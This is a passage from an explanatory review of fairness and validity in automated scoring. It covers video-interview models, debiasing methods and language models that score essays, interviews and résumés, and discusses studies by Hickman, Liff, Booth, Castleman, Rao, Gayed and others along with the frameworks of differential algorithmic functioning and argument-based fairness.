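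These calculations are approximate because they treat rank correlations as ordinary correlations and assume that the predictions have the same spread as least-squares predictions. When an employer ranks applicants and takes the top few, the standardised gap affects who is chosen, whatever its cause.

### Does the model keep different qualities apart?

Hickman and colleagues examined whether these models measure the traits they are meant to measure. They collected three sets of mock interviews with a total of 1,073 online workers and students. They trained one group of models to predict people's answers to personality questionnaires and another to predict interviewers' ratings of the same traits.

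They summarised the results with the indices introduced earlier. C1 is the average agreement on the same trait. D1 is how far that agreement exceeds the correlations between different traits across methods, and D2 is how far it exceeds those within one method.

| What the model predicted | Interview questions | C1 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Same as in training | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
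| Interviewers' ratings | Same as in training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Interviewers' ratings | New | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The self-report models were close to useless, and with new questions their C1 fell below 0.10. The models of interviewers' ratings did much better and lost little accuracy on new questions, which matters because some vendors let employers write their own. The interviewer-rating models also separated the traits better than the interview ratings in a 2005 study, which Hickman and colleagues cite as a benchmark and which had a C1 of 0.32 and a D2 of −0.11.

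However, the interviewers and the model used the same recordings, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between interview ratings and ratings by, say, former colleagues. If both give higher scores for a confident manner, C1 will be high for the wrong reason. The interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 on average with self-reports, compared with 0.33 for extraversion. Self-reports have faults too, but a model that predicts interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness reasonably well may still be a poor measure of how conscientious an applicant is.

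The averages also don't show how much the predictions for different traits overlapped. When Hickman and colleagues applied the models from their third sample to new questions, the predicted scores for different traits correlated about 0.39 with each other, slightly more than the 0.36 between predictions and ratings of the same trait. Word count was one shared predictor. In all three samples, people who talked more got higher predicted scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness. A long answer may reflect careful preparation or just a liking for talking. The conscientiousness models also gave higher scores for long words and lower scores for words of assent such as "yes" and "OK".

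The scores were not very stable either. Ninety-nine students answered the same questions twice, an average of about 16 days apart. Scores from models trained on interviewers' ratings correlated 0.70 between the two occasions for extraversion and 0.65 for conscientiousness, but only 0.23 for emotional stability. An employer who rejected an applicant for low emotional stability might well have accepted the same person two weeks later.

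### Evidence from a vendor

Most of the research used students in mock interviews, but Liff, Mondragon and colleagues studied real applicants in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells such assessments, so they had a commercial interest in the results and access to data that university researchers lack.

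Liff and colleagues built models for 15 competencies, such as adaptability, problem solving and communication. Thirty trained raters scored the recordings, and at least two of them rated each answer. The researchers trained the models only on transcripts, leaving out voice and face, partly because earlier research had found larger group differences in models that included nonverbal behaviour.

Predicted scores correlated 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency, considerably higher than in Hickman and colleagues' study. Scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 with each other, and communication correlated 0.74 with the rest. Liff and colleagues expected some overlap, since problem solving and adaptability are less distinct than two personality traits, but they also concluded there was "likely a high common method effect".

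If one common factor explains the correlations of 0.58 among these scores, it accounts for about 87 per cent of the variance in the sum of five of them. An employer that adds up five scores is then ranking people mostly on that factor, even if it means to balance five qualities. The factor might be general ability or just fluent speech. If it is fluent speech, people interviewing in their second language will lose points on every competency.

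The group differences were small, with Cohen's d ranging from −0.14 to 0.06 across gender, race and age in the main sample. This shows that automated scores need not produce large gaps, but it is weak evidence that the model removed any, because the human ratings had almost no gap (an average d of −0.02). Dividing such a gap by an accuracy of 0.66 would only increase its size to 0.03.

Liff and colleagues also had no record of the applicants' race, gender or age in that sample. Another model estimated these from still images, and in an earlier study it was 87 per cent accurate for race. Such errors mix the groups together and make gaps look smaller. If 13 per cent of the labels were wrong at random in two groups of equal size, the observed gap would be about a quarter smaller than the real one. That would not make a large gap look trivial, and the gaps were also modest, between −0.20 and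 0.10, in four samples of employees or applicants from particular employers.

In five organisations, the automated scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of job performance. One of these measures was customers' satisfaction after dealing with 259 call-centre employees. The correlation is modest, but it may be the most useful result because it does not depend on interview ratings. It shows that the scores carry some information about people's work as well as about the raters' opinions.

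### Removing predictors that reveal gender

A model can usually infer gender from a voice, even when gender is not one of its inputs. Booth, Hickman and colleagues tested two ways to remove this information in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021). From 733 participants, they chose 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average hireability ratings, so that the model could not learn a gender gap from the ratings.

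In the first method, *gender-norming*, they standardised every feature separately for men and women, so that both groups had the same average and spread. American employers are not allowed to adjust scores this way, but researchers can still study the effect. In the second, *predictor removal*, they trained a model to guess each person's gender, deleted the ten features that contributed most, and repeated this until the guesses were about as accurate as chance.

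They measured how well a model could identify gender by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect model. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Features used to predict hireability | Accuracy | Accuracy for women minus men | Adverse impact ratio | Identifying gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
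| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| All three, gender-normed | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| All three, after predictor removal | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Gender-norming barely helped, and for words alone it made gender easier to identify, raising the figure from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because most people never use most of the words on the list. An unused word counts as zero for everyone before the adjustment, but afterwards it has one value for all men and another for all women, so the value reveals the person's gender.

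Predictor removal eliminated the difference in accuracy between women and men and raised the adverse impact ratio, but it lowered accuracy from 0.46 to 0.38. It removed about a third of the word features, nearly all the voice features and every visual feature. Booth and colleagues thought the remaining accuracy might still be acceptable.

Scoring only applicants' words may be a simpler option. In the table, a words-only model with no predictors removed had the same adverse impact ratio as the model after predictor removal, and it was almost as accurate as the model with all the features. Adding the voice and face raised accuracy by only 0.01 and lowered the ratio from 0.87 to 0.76, so an employer would have little reason to analyse applicants' faces.

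The ratios are again less informative than they look. Each was calculated by selecting the top 10 per cent, or 52 people, and dividing the lower selection rate by the higher. Choosing 52 people at random from 262 men and 262 women would give an average ratio of about 0.82 and would fail the four-fifths rule nearly half the time. A ratio of 0.87 is therefore no worse than the average from random selection, and 0.76 is not far below it. The ratios also varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.11, although every run used the same 524 people. The very low ratio for face and movement is harder to attribute to chance.

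### Penalising the gap during training

Instead of deleting features, developers can tell the algorithm to avoid group differences while it chooses the weights. Liff and colleagues used this method, *multipenalty optimization*. The algorithm makes the following total as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × penalty for large weights + β × penalty for group differences

The first penalty is common in machine learning and stops the model from fitting random quirks in the data. The second pushes the groups' average scores closer together. When β is zero, the algorithm ignores the groups. As β increases, the gaps shrink and the predictions usually match the human ratings less well. Two psychologists compared the results for different values of β and chose one that made the gaps small with little loss of accuracy.

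The algorithm requires data on people's groups during training, but the finished model applies the same weights to everybody. The algorithm can give a useful feature a smaller weight instead of discarding it, as predictor removal would, and can reduce gaps by gender, race and age at the same time. Liff and colleagues cite research by Caleb Rottman's team as showing that the algorithm works better on interview data than predictor removal. Rottman is on HireVue's data science team, so this evidence also comes from the vendor.

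### Why a smaller gap may not mean better measurement

A penalty can remove an error in the ratings or introduce a new one, and the usual statistics may look the same in both cases. Suppose human raters score group A 0.3 points higher than group B on conscientiousness, and a model without a penalty reproduces their ratings perfectly. The gap could reflect a real difference between the groups or an error in the ratings.

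In the first case, the groups are equally conscientious, but the raters reward talkativeness, which is more common in A. The raters' score is T + 0.5C, as before. A strong penalty makes the algorithm drop talkativeness, so the new score is T.

In the second case, the raters are accurate and group A really is more conscientious by 0.3. The features also include a habit of speech, Z, that is unrelated to conscientiousness but averages 0.6 higher in group B. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy now means giving people credit for this habit, and the new score is proportional to T + 0.5Z.

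| | Raters reward talkativeness | Raters are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B, before and after the penalty | 0.3, then 0 | 0.3, then 0 |
| Correlation with the ratings, before and after | 1.00, then 0.89 | 1.00, then 0.89 |
| Correlation with true conscientiousness, before and after | 0.89, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.89 |

A developer sees only the first two rows, which are the same in both situations. In the first, the apparent loss of accuracy is an improvement, because the model no longer reproduces the raters' mistake. In the second, the model has become worse and now scores applicants from B 0.3 points higher than equally conscientious applicants from A.

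Predictor removal has the same limitation. Booth and colleagues give the example of a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting. Strength helps predict a person's sex, so deleting every feature related to sex would also delete strength, which the job requires.

To tell the two situations apart, an employer needs a measure of conscientiousness from outside the interview, such as a count of mistakes in people's work. It could score the same recordings with and without the penalty and compare both sets of scores with that measure. If the penalised scores follow the measure more closely, the gap was at least partly contamination. If they follow it less closely, the penalty has narrowed the gap but made the measurement worse, and the employer has to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

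## 2023–2026: Language models as scorers of essays, interviews and résumés

The video-interview models learned their scoring rules from human ratings of similar interviews. Since about 2023, employers and schools have also been able to use a general-purpose *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The user writes a *prompt* containing the question, a scoring rubric and an applicant's answer, and the model returns a score, often without any rated answers to learn from.

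A model given no ratings from a company's interviewers cannot copy their mistakes, but it may still reproduce patterns from its training, such as an association between certain phrases and competence. The employer still needs human ratings to check the model's scores for bias, because the tests for machine-learning measurement bias compare people with the same ground truth, which here comes from those ratings.

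It is also harder to find out what produces a language model's score. Booth and colleagues could delete the features that revealed gender from their interview model. An employer that sends answers to a commercial language model has no list of features to delete, so it can only change the prompt or the answer and see whether the score changes. Asking the model to explain its score is a poor substitute. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) read models' explanations for choosing between equally qualified applicants. Some cited better formatting, although both résumés were formatted similarly.

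Scores can also change from one run to the next. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) needed about ten runs per answer to get a stable average. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of wording differs between models, so a prompt that works well with one may not suit another.

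Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested how much a better prompt improves scoring. Three models scored 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders, and their agreement with human scores was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With a rubric and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o reached 0.46, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.30. When the prompt also described the pupils' age group and included five essays with human scores, agreement rose to 0.72, 0.60 and 0.69 respectively. PEG, an older type of scoring engine trained on many human ratings, reached 0.76, and two human raters reached 0.91 on a small subsample. The five examples help because they show the model the human raters' standards, including any errors in them.

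Other comparisons of model and human scores vary as widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement was generally moderate to good. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found relatively weak agreement for GPT and Llama models without task-specific training. These models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than human raters did. Even good agreement is limited evidence of validity because, as Pita (2026) points out in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, a model can give the same answer as a human by relying on something that merely tends to accompany the construct.

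### Interviews from India and the United Kingdom

For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues recruited 100 students at an Indian university and 100 job seekers living in the United Kingdom or Ireland. Each recorded answers to five general interview questions. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and employers with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

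Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts. Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower on hireability, positive impression and storytelling, but only GPT-4o scored them lower on self-promotion. For hireability, the published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen UK transcript would outscore a randomly chosen Indian one about 76 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 80 per cent with Gemini, counting ties as half.

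Rao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the language of the answers. Longer sentences went with lower scores, and so did simpler, more readable language. If the job does not require a particular style of speech, these effects could be contamination. The two effects are hard to separate because the readability formula includes sentence length, and the two measures correlated −0.93. After the researchers accounted for sentence length, readability, vocabulary variety, and hedging and assertive words, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. The researchers suggest that the models had culturally conditioned preferences.

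That may be so, but the equation contains no measure of how good the answers were. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older. Some questions concerned work experience and leadership, so the older participants probably had more to tell. This might be why storytelling showed the largest gap. The UK participants were also speaking their first language. Errors in transcribing Indian accents could have lowered some scores, although a manual check of 30 per cent of the transcripts found that most errors involved names. The results could therefore reflect impact, measurement bias or both.

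Recruiters from both countries could rate the transcripts without knowing where they came from, but their ratings might reflect the same preferences as the models' scores. Researchers could avoid needing a measure of quality by running an experiment. They could write two versions of each answer, one in typical Indian English and one in typical British English, with the applicant's experience and actions unchanged, and compare the scores.

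Rao and colleagues ran an experiment of this type by making eight versions of each of 50 Indian transcripts, using names that suggested a man or a woman, northern or southern India, and an upper or lower caste. Region and caste had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a small effect on two of the four qualities, but it disappeared in stricter comparisons. Because the versions differed only in the name, any reliable difference in scores would have been evidence of bias, however good or bad the answers were. But none of the transcripts received a British name, so the experiment cannot explain the gap between the two countries. These results may also not apply to the newer models that have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

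### Résumés with a known ranking

Because there was no measure of applicants' quality, Castleman and colleagues invented applicants whose ranking they knew. They collected 186 job advertisements and had two language models write résumés with every required qualification. They made weaker applicants by removing one to three of those qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three that the employer listed as preferred. Nine models then had to pick the better applicant in each pair or abstain. In some pairs the applicants had the same qualifications, so the correct response was to abstain.

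The ranges in the table show how results varied with the model that wrote the résumés. The last column is for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
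| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The 2025 models did much better than the 2024 ones when the applicants were closely matched. For most models, nearly all errors on unequal pairs were unnecessary abstentions, and an employer could pass those pairs to a human reader. The rate of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower on average with real résumés from an online forum.

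Castleman and colleagues use "discriminant validity" to mean abstaining between equally qualified applicants, which is not what psychometricians mean by the term. A screener that gave every applicant nearly the same mark for leadership as for technical skill would lack discriminant validity in the psychometric sense, even if it always abstained between equals. A screener that abstained every time would score 100 per cent on their measure but be useless. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96 per cent of equal pairs, but it also abstained on many pairs where one applicant was better. They also use "criterion validity" in an unusual way, to mean choosing the résumé with more of the listed qualifications. The study has no data on job performance.

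The researchers also added names, awards or memberships that suggested a Black or white man or woman. When these signals were explicit and the models could abstain, they chose white men over equally qualified applicants in 14 per cent of pairs, compared with an average of 24 per cent for the other groups. When the models had to choose, white men again had the lowest selection rate overall. GPT-5 chose the groups at nearly equal rates, and in a sales job for German speakers the gap was smaller or reversed. In pairs with unequal qualifications, the models overrated each group about equally often.

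Earlier research had found bias in the opposite direction. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which language models screening résumés disadvantaged Black and female names. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers have since overcorrected while training models to avoid bias, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. The explicit signals of group membership may also not be equivalent. One template was an award from a national association for professionals of the applicant's group, and an association for white men would strike many readers as odd.

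### Changing an answer to see what moves the score

Rewriting answers can expose contamination even when nobody knows which applicants are best. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tried this with a test, run by the company they work for, in which students explain how they would handle difficult situations. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so writing quality is irrelevant. Models from the GPT-5 series search each answer for relevant behaviour, and an ordinary regression fitted to human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

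They altered 545 answers, which originally averaged 3.11 points and had the reading difficulty of text for American tenth-graders.

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Repeated in full | 2.82 |
| Added a restatement of the scenario, making it 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Added a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Changed about 30% of the characters at random | 2.98 |
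| Rewritten for third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten for college reading level | 3.22 |
| Matched with a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Walsh and Ivan cite a study of an earlier type of system in which repeating an answer raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. In this system, repetition lowered scores and padding made no difference, which is good evidence that length alone does not raise scores.

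The evidence is weaker for people writing in a second language, because they tend to make errors in grammar and phrasing rather than random changes to letters, and Walsh and Ivan did not compare groups of students. Style also still had some effect, with scores for the simplest and most complex versions differing by 0.33 points, more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Few groups would differ that much in reading level, but a small effect in the same direction on every question can matter more in a total score, as talkativeness did in the invented job interview.

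### Essay scores by ethnicity and first language

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS compared GPT-4o's essay scores with human ones. The model penalised Asian American students more than other groups, according to The Hechinger Report. FutureEd's version of the article gives average scores for 13,121 essays of 3.7 from human raters and 2.8 from GPT-4o. For Asian American students the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, a drop of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang did not consider the extra penalty very large, but wrote that it "doesn't seem fair".

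A model could produce this result without responding to anything connected with ethnicity. Suppose its scores rise by only two-thirds of a point for each additional point from the human raters. It will then deduct more from stronger essays, and an essay 0.6 points above average will lose an extra 0.2 points, which is the whole difference. But such a model should also have deducted different amounts from white, Black and Hispanic students if their average human scores differed, and the actual deductions were about the same. Researchers cannot settle the matter from average scores and need to compare Asian American students with other students who received the same score from human raters.

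Huang and Wilson compared the scoring errors of PEG and three language models for pupils who were still learning English, about 40 per cent of their sample. Before the researchers accounted for the human score, PEG's errors were on average 0.69 points larger for English learners, on a scale from 6 to 30, while the language models showed no significant difference in total scores. After they accounted for it, the pattern reversed. Whether a pupil was an English learner explained a further 0.9 to 1.6 per cent of the variance in the language models' errors, but no significant amount of the variance in PEG's.

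Two errors can cancel out when groups are compared without matching pupils on human scores. If a model adds a point to every weak essay and takes a point from every English learner, and most English learners write weak essays, their average score will look about right. Comparing pupils with equal human scores reveals the penalty. However, Huang and Wilson's measure is a share of variance and has no sign, so it does not show whether the models marked English learners too low or too high. Even a perfect scoring model would show some difference, because random error in the human ratings makes the matching imperfect.

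In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3, an openly available Google model from 2025, on 480 essays with human scores. He then had it score 12,100 others from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. These included 1,100 essays by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, not the exact human score.

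Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. Hindi speakers also scored high for their band and Italian speakers did not, so the pattern is not simply European. It also doesn't follow the number of training essays. Korean speakers had written 56 of them and Spanish speakers 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed also cites a 2025 study in which a version of GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers more than the other three groups examined, so the effect may not be limited to Gemma.

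Gayed offers two explanations and says the data cannot distinguish between them. The model may respond to features of style that the rubric does not reward, or the European writers may have written better essays within each band. The medium band, for example, covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and writers from a higher-scoring group are more likely to be near its top.

A rough calculation suggests that real differences in quality explain only part of the gap. If human scores are normally distributed in each region, the shares of essays in the three bands imply that European writers in the medium band averaged about 0.08 points higher than East Asian ones. Random error in the human ratings makes the expected difference in quality larger because, as in Kelley's formula, true scores tend to be closer to the group's average than observed scores are. With a reliability of 0.8, the expected difference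 is about 0.16 points, half of what Gayed found. Exact human scores or a second set of ratings would give a better estimate.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models for scoring French essays and found no overall bias by language or gender. A small bias by language appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly.

Rubin and Grissom had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, use rubrics to score how aspiring school principals in Tennessee would hire teachers. They checked for bias with an equation of the same form as the one for comparing regression lines, with terms for the scorer (human or model), the applicant's group, and the product of the two. The coefficient of the product measures how much a model widens or narrows the gap between groups in the human scores. These coefficients were generally small and not significant for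 race or sex.

The check had little statistical power to detect bias by race. About 87 per cent of the participants were white, and the researchers set aside a quarter of the answers for designing the prompts, so the written test probably included fewer than 20 non-white people. The check also treated the human scores as the standard. Rubin and Grissom warn that models that add no bias of their own may still repeat the human raters' bias at the same rate.

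### Differential algorithmic functioning

*Differential algorithmic functioning* (DAF), which dates from 2024, applies the logic of DIF to decisions. Instead of people with the same test score, it compares people with the same value of a *fair variable*, a characteristic that may legitimately affect the decision. Let D = 1 mean that a model selects someone, W the fair variable and g the group. The model is free of DAF if

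P(D = 1 | W, g)

is the same for every group at each level of W. Researchers can use adapted versions of the Mantel–Haenszel procedure or logistic regression, and DAF can be uniform or non-uniform, like DIF.

Gayed's figures allow a partial check. Among essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model also placed 79 per cent of those by European writers and 56 per cent of those by East Asian writers in that band. The odds ratio is about 3, or −2.6 on the scale that ETS uses for test questions, which is well inside its category C. But the raters' bands are a coarse way to match essays, so some of the difference may reflect better essays by the European writers within the high band.

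Whether a model shows bias can depend on the cutoff used for a decision. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* used differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) to study models that predict which pupils will leave school early, and found biases at different cutoffs in different models. It recommends that researchers publish the range of cutoffs within which a model shows no bias. A company that buys a résumé screener would need to know whether it shows bias at the cutoff the company plans to use.

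The result of a DAF analysis also depends on who chooses the fair variable. Suppose a screener invites 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones in both groups. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants are strong, and in group B, 40 of 100 are. The screener invites 56 people from A and 44 from B, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, but it has no DAF when strength is the fair variable. Suppose the employer then defines a strong applicant as one with five years of unbroken employment. A capable woman who took a year off to care for a child counts as weak. The screener may reject her for an irrelevant reason, but the analysis still shows no DAF. As with anchor items, the researcher has to assume that the matching variable is fair.

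Castleman and colleagues did not need to find such a variable, because they wrote equal qualifications into both résumés. Rao and colleagues would need one, such as a trustworthy rating of each answer's content, to interpret the difference between UK and Indian transcripts. Sentence length cannot serve as that variable, since answers with equally long sentences may differ greatly in quality.

### Argument-based fairness

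People may object to a test for reasons that comparing matched groups cannot address, such as a definition of a good answer that comes from one culture. In *Toward Argument-Based Fairness with an Application to AI-Enhanced Educational Assessments*, Huggins-Manley, Booth and D'Mello propose that test makers set out an explicit argument that their test is fair and develop that argument with the people the test affects. They illustrate the parts of such an argument with a classroom reading test meant to be culturally inclusive for Black American pupils.

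| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that would support the argument if true | The content includes the pupils' daily cultural experiences |
| Warrant | A feature the test must have for the claim to hold | The texts reflect Black pupils' lives |
| Assumption | The kind of evidence that the warrant requires | Some of these pupils help to develop the content |
| Evidence | What the test makers have actually done or found | Five Black pupils helped to write the texts |
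| Rebuttal | A reason to doubt the argument | Pupils at a school with a dominant white culture may write for that culture |

The test makers may respond to the rebuttal by recruiting pupils from other schools or giving up the claim. This method can handle objections that a DIF or DAF analysis would miss, and parents or applicants can take part without learning psychometrics. But it has no fixed standard of proof. Test makers gather evidence until they satisfy the people involved, who might accept a poor argument or reject a good one.

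The claim about the reading test needs no matching variable because it does not compare groups' scores, but a claim that a model treats equally qualified people alike needs one, or an assumption to replace it. Huggins-Manley and colleagues also apply their approach to the mock video interviews in which Booth's team studied gender bias. They assume that gender is unrelated to hireability for an unspecified management job, so women and men should have the same distribution of ratings. They acknowledge that this might not hold for a trait such as agreeableness, on which women and men may really differ. Their case study is only an illustration. It still lacks some of the evidence and has not yet involved outside stakeholders.

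The same assumption would make the gap between Rao and colleagues' UK and Indian transcripts evidence of bias, but here it means assuming that a group of students answered as well as a group that included many older, more experienced job seekers.
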